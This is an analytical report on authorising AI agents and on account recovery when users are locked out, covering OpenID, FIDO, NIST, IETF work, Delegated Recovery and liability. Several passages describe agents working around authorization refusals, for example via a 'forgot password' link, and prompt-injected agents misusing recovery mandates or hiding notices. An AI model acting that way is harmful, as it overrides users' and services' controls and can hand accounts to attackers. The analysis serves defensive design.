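South calls cancelling permissions promptly a "largely unsolved" problem. After a user cancels an agent's access at the login system, other services may keep accepting tokens that the system has already issued. Copies made further down a chain are even harder to cancel.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services notify each other of security events almost immediately. The login system can report that a user has withdrawn an agent's access, and every connected service can then end the agent's session. The newer OpenID Provider Commands specification lets the login system directly instruct services to end the session. Both work only between services that have set them up.

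A short lifetime limits the damage if no cancellation signal arrives, but an agent making ten requests a second could still make 36,000 in the hour before the example token expired. South therefore suggests limiting the number of uses as well. A token limited to 20 requests would stop working after the 20th, however late the cancellation arrived.

Cancelling a token can leave the agent registered with the service, and South recommends removing the registration too. This matters after an account takeover, because an intruder with an hour inside an account could approve their own agent, with its own token and perhaps its own key. If the owner then recovers the account and changes the password, the intruder's agent may remain connected. The owner would have to find it in a list of connected agents, if the service provides one.

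### Sites that don't take part

OAuth tokens work only if the service issues or accepts them. Many sites offer customers only web pages, where there are no tokens to check.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, covers part of this gap. The agent's platform attaches a cryptographic signature to each web request, so a site can tell where the request comes from without relying on the browser's label, the subject of a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. South reports that the security company Cloudflare and others support the proposal. The signature identifies the company running the agent, but not which customer the agent works for or what that customer allowed. Like an accurate browser label, it also makes an unwelcome agent easier to block.

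Ganesan's design can store an old-style token for a service that supports nothing better and hide it from the model. Like a password vault, this protects the secret but gives the service no sign that an agent is acting. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to go on sharing passwords with consumer agents until the secure alternative is just as easy.

### How far the proposals have got

| Proposal | Date | Form |
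|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | January 2025 | Research design |
| South's OpenID Foundation white paper | October 2025 | Survey of standards and open problems |
| NIST concept paper | February 2026 | Questions for a planned project |
| FIDO Alliance working group | April 2026 | Standards in development |
| IETF draft on agent authentication | July 2026 | Draft guidance |
| Ganesan's Agent Authenticator | November 2026 | Design, not yet built |

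South's white paper finds that existing standards work well when one organisation controls both the agent and the tools and the user is present, but may fall short when agents cross between companies, work unattended for long periods or serve several people. An agent helping someone with a shop or bank account usually crosses between companies. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect more detailed control from identity systems than organisations have so far provided.

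NIST's work began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper on how an agent can prove its authority, how to handle action on someone's behalf, and how to tie an agent's identity to a person's. It concentrates on agents inside organisations. The first phase excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, which would rule out a customer's own agent at an online shop. Later phases might cover agents that serve the public or individuals.

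The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Fisher and Galluzzo's August post draws on them and lists five practices to avoid: shared credentials, long-lived keys, overly broad access, agents running under the user's own computer account, and too much reliance on human approval. They say consumer agents are the harder case, because a service has little or no control over the agent's identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, summarises the responses and invites further comments with no deadline. A draft project description is still to come.

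The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is the most likely source of a standard for consumers. In April 2026 it set up a working group on how users can authorise agents without exposing their passwords (FIDO Alliance, 2026). At launch, the group's chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. Amazon is helping to lead this work although it blocks some agents from its own store. A separate FIDO group on payments is starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard contributed.

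The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the working group's aims, including a way for users to see and withdraw what an agent can do, but lists no finished specification. In August, Fisher and Galluzzo described FIDO's work on agents' logins as "still in early phases". In September, Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unresolved who is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it. The group doesn't appear to have published a draft since.

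The IETF's work overlaps with all of this. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing standards to agents instead of writing new protocols. Ganesan cites a renamed version by the same six people as an IETF working group document, which suggests that the group has adopted it, though it is still a draft. The OAuth group held several online meetings in September on how its standard should handle software that acts with less human involvement. Flanagan cautions that discussion in the group doesn't amount to acceptance.

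Ganesan's design is the most detailed and the least tested. It has no full implementation, no measurements and no formal proof of its security. A table lists past attacks that, in Ganesan's own judgement, the design would have blocked or contained. The design relies on hardware already in many laptops and phones and works with existing passkeys, but services would have to start accepting its mandates.

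### A user who can't log in

Nearly all these proposals start from a user who can log in.

| Source | What the user does before the agent can act |
|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Logs in to the OpenID Provider, registers the agent and signs a delegation token |
| South's white paper | Logs in and approves the agent's permissions |
| Ganesan | Signs a mandate with a passkey |
| FIDO Alliance | Is an "authenticated user", by a method still to be specified |
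| Booth and colleagues | Not settled |

This work hardly covers account recovery. Ganesan's paper, the NIST concept paper, the August post and FIDO's two descriptions of its plans do not mention it. South and colleagues leave it out where they explain the login, the tokens and the permissions. South's white paper discusses consent, delegation, cancellation and the removal of agents at length, but does not discuss users who have lost their login, and none of its six example cases is about one.

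The documents for the three designs support the claim that delegation assumes a working login. Those from NIST and FIDO support it less firmly, because both bodies are still deciding what to build. NIST's concept paper also lists the *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which contain NIST's recovery rules, among the documents the project will apply. The paper concentrates on organisations, where recovery is easier than it is for an online shop's customers.

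The omission is understandable, because these proposals cover what a known user may hand to an agent and leave it to the login system to establish who the user is. But this makes delegation depend on account recovery. At the invented bank, the 5% of impostors whom the help desk lets in could then log in and approve their own agents. Every field of the resulting tokens would be correct, including the `sub` field, which would name the real customer.

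Ganesan's design recommends passkeys that stay on one device, which are harder to steal than synced ones but are lost with the device. It lists several events that cancel an agent's credential, including the mandate's expiry and an administrator's decision, but the loss of the user's passkey isn't one of them. An agent could therefore continue routine work for a locked-out user until the mandate expired, while any action needing fresh approval would wait for a passkey the user no longer has. A thief who had the phone and could unlock it could approve those actions.

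The case closest to a locked-out user in South's white paper is a user who has no account with the service yet. The KYAPay protocol, meant for this case, gives the user's agent a token that combines verified facts about the user's identity with payment details, so the agent can sign up and pay in one step. This works because a new account has no earlier owner to protect. Like a passport, the token would help with an existing account only if the service knew who opened it.

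## How much of a recovery an agent should be allowed to do

No published rule sets how much an agent may do while its user is locked out. NIST wrote its recovery rules for people, and delegation protocols are designed for users who can log in. Combining the two gives a fairly detailed answer, but every step that joins them is an inference because no standards body has proposed the combination.

### When only the agent's permission has lapsed

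If the shoe-return agent's token expires before the shop has processed the return, the agent should stop and ask the customer, who can approve a new permission on the shop's own page. The customer's passkey and recovery settings stay as they were.

NIST requires a user to log in before a service adds an authenticator to their account. The login must be at the highest assurance level the account supports, or at the level at which the new authenticator will be used if that is lower. A token is not a login, so by inference an agent can't use one to give itself a passkey.

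Agents may look for a way around a refusal. In an OpenID Foundation announcement (2026), Nick Davis of the login company Okta described agents working around such limits "in increasingly complex ways". A "forgot password" link is an obvious workaround for an agent with access to the user's inbox.

The Foundation's AuthZEN group, which standardises how software asks whether someone may do something, is developing an alternative. McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, a draft published in June, proposes a refusal that someone can be asked to reconsider. Applied to the shoe return, it would work like this:

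1. The agent tries to continue, and the shop's software asks its policy system whether to allow it.
2. The policy system refuses, but marks the refusal as one that an approval could change. This offer expires, after ten minutes in the draft's example.
3. The shop's software submits a request for approval, tied to that exact refusal.
4. It gets back a case handle, which still works hours or days later, even if the program has restarted.
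5. The approver, here the customer, says yes or no.
6. After a yes, the software asks the policy system again. The system applies the rules in force at that moment and can still refuse.

An approval never grants access by itself. In the draft's example, it lasts four hours, and by default it covers only the user, action and item in the original refusal. Copying its reference number doesn't give someone else access, because the policy system checks whom the approval was for. If the software can't determine the status of a case, it should refuse the request. McGuinness's *Authorization Denied Is No Longer Enough* calls this approach "deny, but escalate".

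The draft leaves two gaps for the shoe return. It does not define how an approver learns of a request, so the request need not reach them through an independent channel. Services must check who may approve a request, including whether people may approve their own, but an agent that operates its user's phone would look like an eligible approver. The draft also leaves issuing new access tokens to a later specification.

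### Three positions on a locked-out user

A user who loses the phone holding their only passkey has no way left to approve an agent. OpenID's draft doesn't solve this, because it requires a service to reject a request if the service can't verify the claimed chain of delegation from user to agent. An older permission might still be valid, but if the user granted it for something else, such as returning shoes, it doesn't cover account recovery.

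A service could ban agents from recovery altogether. As with video selfies, any exception for honest agents would also let in impostors. The ban is easy to explain and needs no new protocol. Users would lose little convenience, since NIST expects recovery to be rare and less convenient than logging in. But the ban is hard to enforce. The service can't easily distinguish an agent that enters an emailed code from the user, so the ban would mostly stop agents that identify themselves.

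A service could instead let an agent finish the recovery under a mandate that the user signed beforehand. Like saved codes and recovery contacts, a mandate would work because the user arranged it before the loss, but it has some advantages over them. It can be limited to one agent, one account and one action. If secure hardware holds the agent's key, nobody can copy it or trick the user into reading it out. The agent could also act while its user is in hospital. Ganesan's design has most of the parts this needs, though it doesn't apply them to recovery. NIST lets a service add its own recovery method after a documented risk analysis.

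The main difficulty is that a recovery mandate has to stay valid for years, because nobody knows when they will lose a phone, while designers of delegation protocols keep permissions short-lived to limit the damage from theft or error. An intruder with an hour inside the account could also sign a mandate for their own agent. Saxe wants services to tell users whenever somebody adds or removes a trusted intermediary, such as a manager who can vouch for them. By the same reasoning, services should also tell users about any new recovery mandate.

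The remaining option is to let the agent open a case and follow it, while a person completes the recovery on an independent channel. The agent would report the loss, watch the deadlines and do the clerical work that wore Henry Dickson out, but it would never hold the evidence that decides the case. The person would use one of NIST's existing recovery methods, so the service would not need a new one. However, people who have just lost a phone often have few independent channels left.

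### Impostors, misled agents and disabled users

| | Impostor with a cloned voice | Agent misled by prompt injection | Disabled user who depends on an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep agents out | Makes no difference | Stops only agents that identify themselves | Locked out unless a person helps |
| Finish under a mandate | A voice can't produce the signature | Can hand over the account | Gets back in without help |
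| Open and follow | Can open a case, but needs the independent channel to finish | Can open a false case | Gets help with everything except the proof |

Keeping agents out of recovery doesn't stop an impostor with a cloned voice, who doesn't need an agent. A mandate protects better against this attack, but only if the help desk can't replace the mandate over the phone. Otherwise the impostor can call and say that the device with the agent's key has broken. Under open and follow, the danger is in the last step, which should not rely on a recovery contact recognising the owner's voice.

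The positions differ more under prompt injection. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people give their agents recovery mandates, and a planted instruction gets 1% of the agents to use them for an attacker, who takes over 1,000 accounts. If those agents could only open cases, the 1,000 owners would each get a notice about a case they hadn't requested, and the attacker would still have to get past the independent channel.

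A waiting period would make the mandate much safer. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5% of owners never respond to notices and the rest have a 70% chance of responding each day. About 76 of the 1,000 takeovers would survive a three-day wait. But the misled agent may manage the inbox that receives the notices. If it hid them from half of the owners, about 540 takeovers would survive.

The best argument against banning agents from account recovery is that some disabled users depend on them. NIST lists people with disabilities among those who may need a trusted referee, because the usual checks shut some of them out. Someone who can't speak clearly or use a touchscreen may do everything online through an agent. That person has no digital channel independent of the agent, which reads and operates them all.

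Open and follow can still work if the proof comes from outside the computer. A trusted referee could see the user in person, or a recovery contact could bring a code to the house. Where that isn't possible, a mandate may be the only way for the user to recover the account without another person taking it over. NIST allows a service to send recovery notices to someone the user has designated. This suggests that the user could sign a mandate for the agent and name a friend to receive the notices, so that someone outside the agent's reach could object during the waiting period.

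The choice of friend matters because a violent partner who received the notices could block a genuine recovery. Saxe similarly warns that knowledge questions give too little protection in cases of domestic violence, where a partner may know the answers. NIST requires services to train trusted referees to notice distress, confusion and coercion, which an automated process would probably miss.

Open and follow seems the best default, because an agent's mistakes do the least harm under it. A recovery mandate is worth offering to people who can't complete the last step themselves, provided it has a waiting period and a person receives the notices.

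### Delegated Recovery, where one service vouches for a user at another

Facebook tried another way of supplying the proof, a protocol that would let people recover an account through whichever other service could best identify them. Its security engineer Brad Hill presented the protocol in January 2017, and *Moving Account Recovery beyond Email and the "Secret" Question* (Hill, 2017) describes it. Facebook's specification, *delegated-recovery*, starts from the weaknesses of emailed reset links. Providers reassign old addresses to new people, and assistants often read executives' email, much as AI agents now do for many more people. People also read email in so many programs that a provider would find it hard to give reset links special protection, even if it could recognise them.

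GitHub, which hosts software projects, adopted the protocol. A GitHub user who chose Facebook as the recovery provider would set it up while still able to log in:

1. GitHub creates a recovery token, encrypts the part that identifies the account and signs the whole.
2. The user's browser carries the token to Facebook.
3. Facebook checks that the user is logged in there, verifies GitHub's signature and stores the token.

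After losing the GitHub login, the user would go back to Facebook:

1. Facebook checks who the user is, more strictly than for an ordinary visit.
2. It adds its own signature to the token, and the browser takes the token back to GitHub.
3. GitHub checks both signatures and asks for any further evidence it wants.
4. GitHub lets the user set up a new login.

Facebook would not learn the GitHub account's name from the token. A thief would need both a stored token and Facebook's signing key to recover an account. *Delegated Account Recovery*, another copy of the specification, advises both services to notify the user and suggests that valuable accounts could require two or more recovery providers.

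The protocol would suit open and follow because the provider knows that it is handling a recovery. It could presumably demand a fresh passkey approval from the user, which an agent working in an already open session couldn't give. But a flaw at the provider could also expose the accounts it vouches for, as the flaw in Meta's support tool could have done if Instagram had vouched for its users elsewhere in spring 2026. A user who lost the only phone that opened both the provider account and the account being recovered couldn't recover through the provider.

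The Delegated Account Recovery protocol never spread far. According to Kerner's *Facebook Advances Delegated Account Recovery Protocol* (2017), Facebook was the only recovery provider and GitHub the only site using it in April 2017. GitHub's *Open sourcing our Delegated Account Recovery implementation* (2017) announced a free software library to spare other sites the "complicated and dangerous code paths". The library's catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *darrrr*, lists it as archived and last changed in March 2020. The specification expired in April 2018, still marked as an unofficial draft.

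GitHub's *Deprecation Notice* (2021) announced the end of the feature. GitHub stopped storing new tokens on 30 September 2021 and stopped accepting old ones on 1 December. It advised users to download their recovery codes instead, and gave no reason for the change. Part of the reason may be in the specification, which notes that many services won't rely on "log in with" buttons alone because they don't want to depend on another company, perhaps a competitor, for access to their own customers. Relying on a competitor to recover accounts raises the same objection.

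OpenID's draft standardises the waiting and the final check, but leaves each service to decide who approves and how. Delegated Recovery, by contrast, standardised how a user proves ownership, but not how an agent could follow the case.

### A lost phone, from Monday to Thursday

The following hypothetical example combines these rules and proposals. A customer logs in to a shop with a password and a phone app, runs an agent on a laptop, and has named a sister as recovery contact. The account has two email addresses on file, and the agent can read mail sent to only one of them.

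| When | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:40 | The customer leaves the phone on a train | |
| Monday 09:10 | The agent opens a case on the public recovery page, identifies itself as an agent and gives the account name. It gets a case number and no account details | Inference from McGuinness's case handle |
| Monday 09:15 | The customer enters the password on the shop's page to report the loss, and the shop suspends the app | NIST |
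| Monday 09:15 | The shop sends notices to both email addresses, with a way to object | Google's practice for held requests |
| Monday to Thursday | The shop waits three days. The agent checks the case and reminds the customer to buy a phone | Apple and Google use waits. The agent's part is an inference |
| Thursday 09:15 | The customer enters the password on the new phone. The shop sends a code to the sister, who hands it over face to face | NIST accepts one code plus a remaining authenticator. Meeting in person is an added precaution |
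| Thursday 09:40 | The customer creates a passkey on the new phone. The shop removes the old app and sends notices again | NIST |
| Thursday 09:41 | The shop ends every open session and cancels every agent's permission | Inference from South's advice on removing agents |
| Thursday 10:00 | The customer logs in with the passkey and approves the agent again, for orders and returns only | Ordinary delegation |

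Anyone could supply what the agent supplies on Monday, so an impostor who opened the same case would get no further than the public page allows. The shop suspends nothing until someone enters the password. NIST requires only one factor for reporting a loss, because leaving a stolen authenticator in use usually does more harm than disabling one by mistake. A misled agent that knew the password could still block the app by reporting a false loss.

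An objection during the three days could come from the real owner warning of an impostor, or from a thief reading email on the stolen phone. Because the shop can't tell which, I infer that it should pause the case and send it to a trusted referee. Cancelling the case would let a thief keep the customer locked out.

The customer finishes on the new phone because the agent operates the laptop. NIST also lets a user who has logged in on one device add an authenticator on another by copying over a single-use code that expires within ten minutes. NIST forbids sending the code by email, but an agent that can see the laptop's screen could read the code and register its own device. Creating the passkey directly on the new phone avoids this risk.

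Cancelling every agent's permission also removes any agent that an intruder may have approved. *Delegated Account Recovery* gives similar advice for its own tokens, which a service should invalidate after a compromise if it issued them while the intruder had access. The customer's own agent loses its permission too, so the customer has to approve it again on Thursday morning.

If the sister lived abroad, the customer could use a code saved on paper instead. An emailed code would also satisfy NIST's rule, but the agent might be able to read it, so it wouldn't show that the customer was present. A customer who had neither a contact nor a paper code would need another method, such as repeating identity proofing if the shop had identified them before, which many online shops never do.

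### When the user cannot act

A stroke can leave a user unable to complete the last step of any recovery. Existing arrangements for helping such users differ in who chooses the helper and what the helper receives.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the helper | What the helper gets |
|---|---|---|
| Power of attorney | The account holder | Legal authority, which most online services have no way to record |
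| Apple's legacy contact | The account holder | A separate credential for some of the data after the holder's death |
| Applicant reference | The account holder or a representative, if the service accepts the person | No access. The reference vouches for the holder's identity or condition |
| Trusted referee | The service or a partner | No access. The referee decides whether the evidence is good enough |

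NIST describes applicant references as representatives of the applicant, not of the service. The service records who they are, may ask for a signed statement, and must explain how vouching could affect them legally. If it chooses to confirm a reference's relationship to the applicant, it must ask for evidence, such as a power of attorney or a professional certification. Services that identify people under 18 must accept applicant references, so a parent can vouch for a child.

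An AI agent can't be an applicant reference, because references have to pass identity proofing, which is only for natural persons. The agent could find a power of attorney among the user's documents and send it to the service, but a person has to vouch for the claim.

NIST's arrangements also don't provide what a family usually needs. They help a service recognise the account holder, who then gets a new authenticator. If the holder can't use it and a daughter registers the passkey on her own phone instead, she is impersonating her parent, even if she has a valid power of attorney. The delegation that Flanagan and colleagues call for would give her a login of her own. Apple's legacy contacts get something similar, but only after the account holder dies.

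An agent that the user approved before the stroke may still have working permission. By inference, it could carry on with routine tasks until that permission expires, but it should not start a recovery or accept wider powers. It could also alert a person the user had named. Once a service has recognised a human delegate, the delegate could decide whether to approve the agent again under their own name.

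A user's death is a simpler case because NIST requires a service to invalidate the user's authenticators promptly. This suggests that the permissions of the user's agents should end too.

### Who bears the loss

None of these designs specifies who pays when a recovery gives the wrong person access to an account. *Delegated Account Recovery* states that using it creates no contract between the services and no obligation to honour a token. OpenID's draft covers approval but not compensation.

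The closest published rules are those the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 2023 on SIM swaps (Federal Register, 2023). Carriers must use secure methods to authenticate a customer before moving a number to a new device or carrier and notify the customer immediately of any such request.

*New Rules for SIM Change and Number Port Out Requests* (2023), a summary by the law firm HWG, also lists a procedure for failed authentication, an account lock, staff training and record-keeping. The rules cover both prepaid and contract customers, and they apply to carriers that resell another network's service. According to LexBlog, carriers must also give customers an easy way to report SIM fraud, investigate promptly and provide documentation of what happened.

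These are duties to take care and keep evidence, and HWG does not list compensation among them. The FCC also delayed several provisions indefinitely because the federal Office of Management and Budget had to approve the paperwork they require. TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) reports that the FCC then tied compliance with all the rules to that approval, which it expected in late November 2024 at the earliest. A customer relying on the rules in court would first have to show that they applied on the day of the swap.

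The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to fine carriers in June 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Back FCC's Power To Impose Fines*. It rejected challenges to nearly $200 million in fines against the three largest carriers for failing to protect customers' data. But a fine goes to the government, not to the customer whose account was emptied. In its comments on the rules, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, urged the FCC to close loopholes that let carriers escape liability in court. The customer bears the loss unless a court, a contract or the service's own policy shifts it.

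Clorox could at least sue its help desk contractor under a contract with agreed procedures. But a consumer whose agent took part in a recovery may face several companies that can each blame another.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| The service restored access without proper checks | The service | The FCC's rules require authentication, but only for phone numbers |
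| The service sent no notice, so the owner couldn't object | The service | The FCC and NIST both require notices, though NIST's guidelines are voluntary for private companies |
| A planted instruction misled the agent | The agent's maker, and perhaps the user who gave it wide access | Neither the FCC's SIM rules nor NIST's recovery rules mention it |
| A recovery contact gave the code to an impostor | The contact | NIST requires services to explain legal risks to applicant references, but has no such rule for recovery contacts |

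By inference, the duties the FCC imposes would also work well for recoveries that involve agents. An account lock could let a customer stop agents from opening recovery cases. The documentation duty would help even more, because a customer who blames an agent has to show that the agent acted. The service's records would show this only if the agent acted under delegation.
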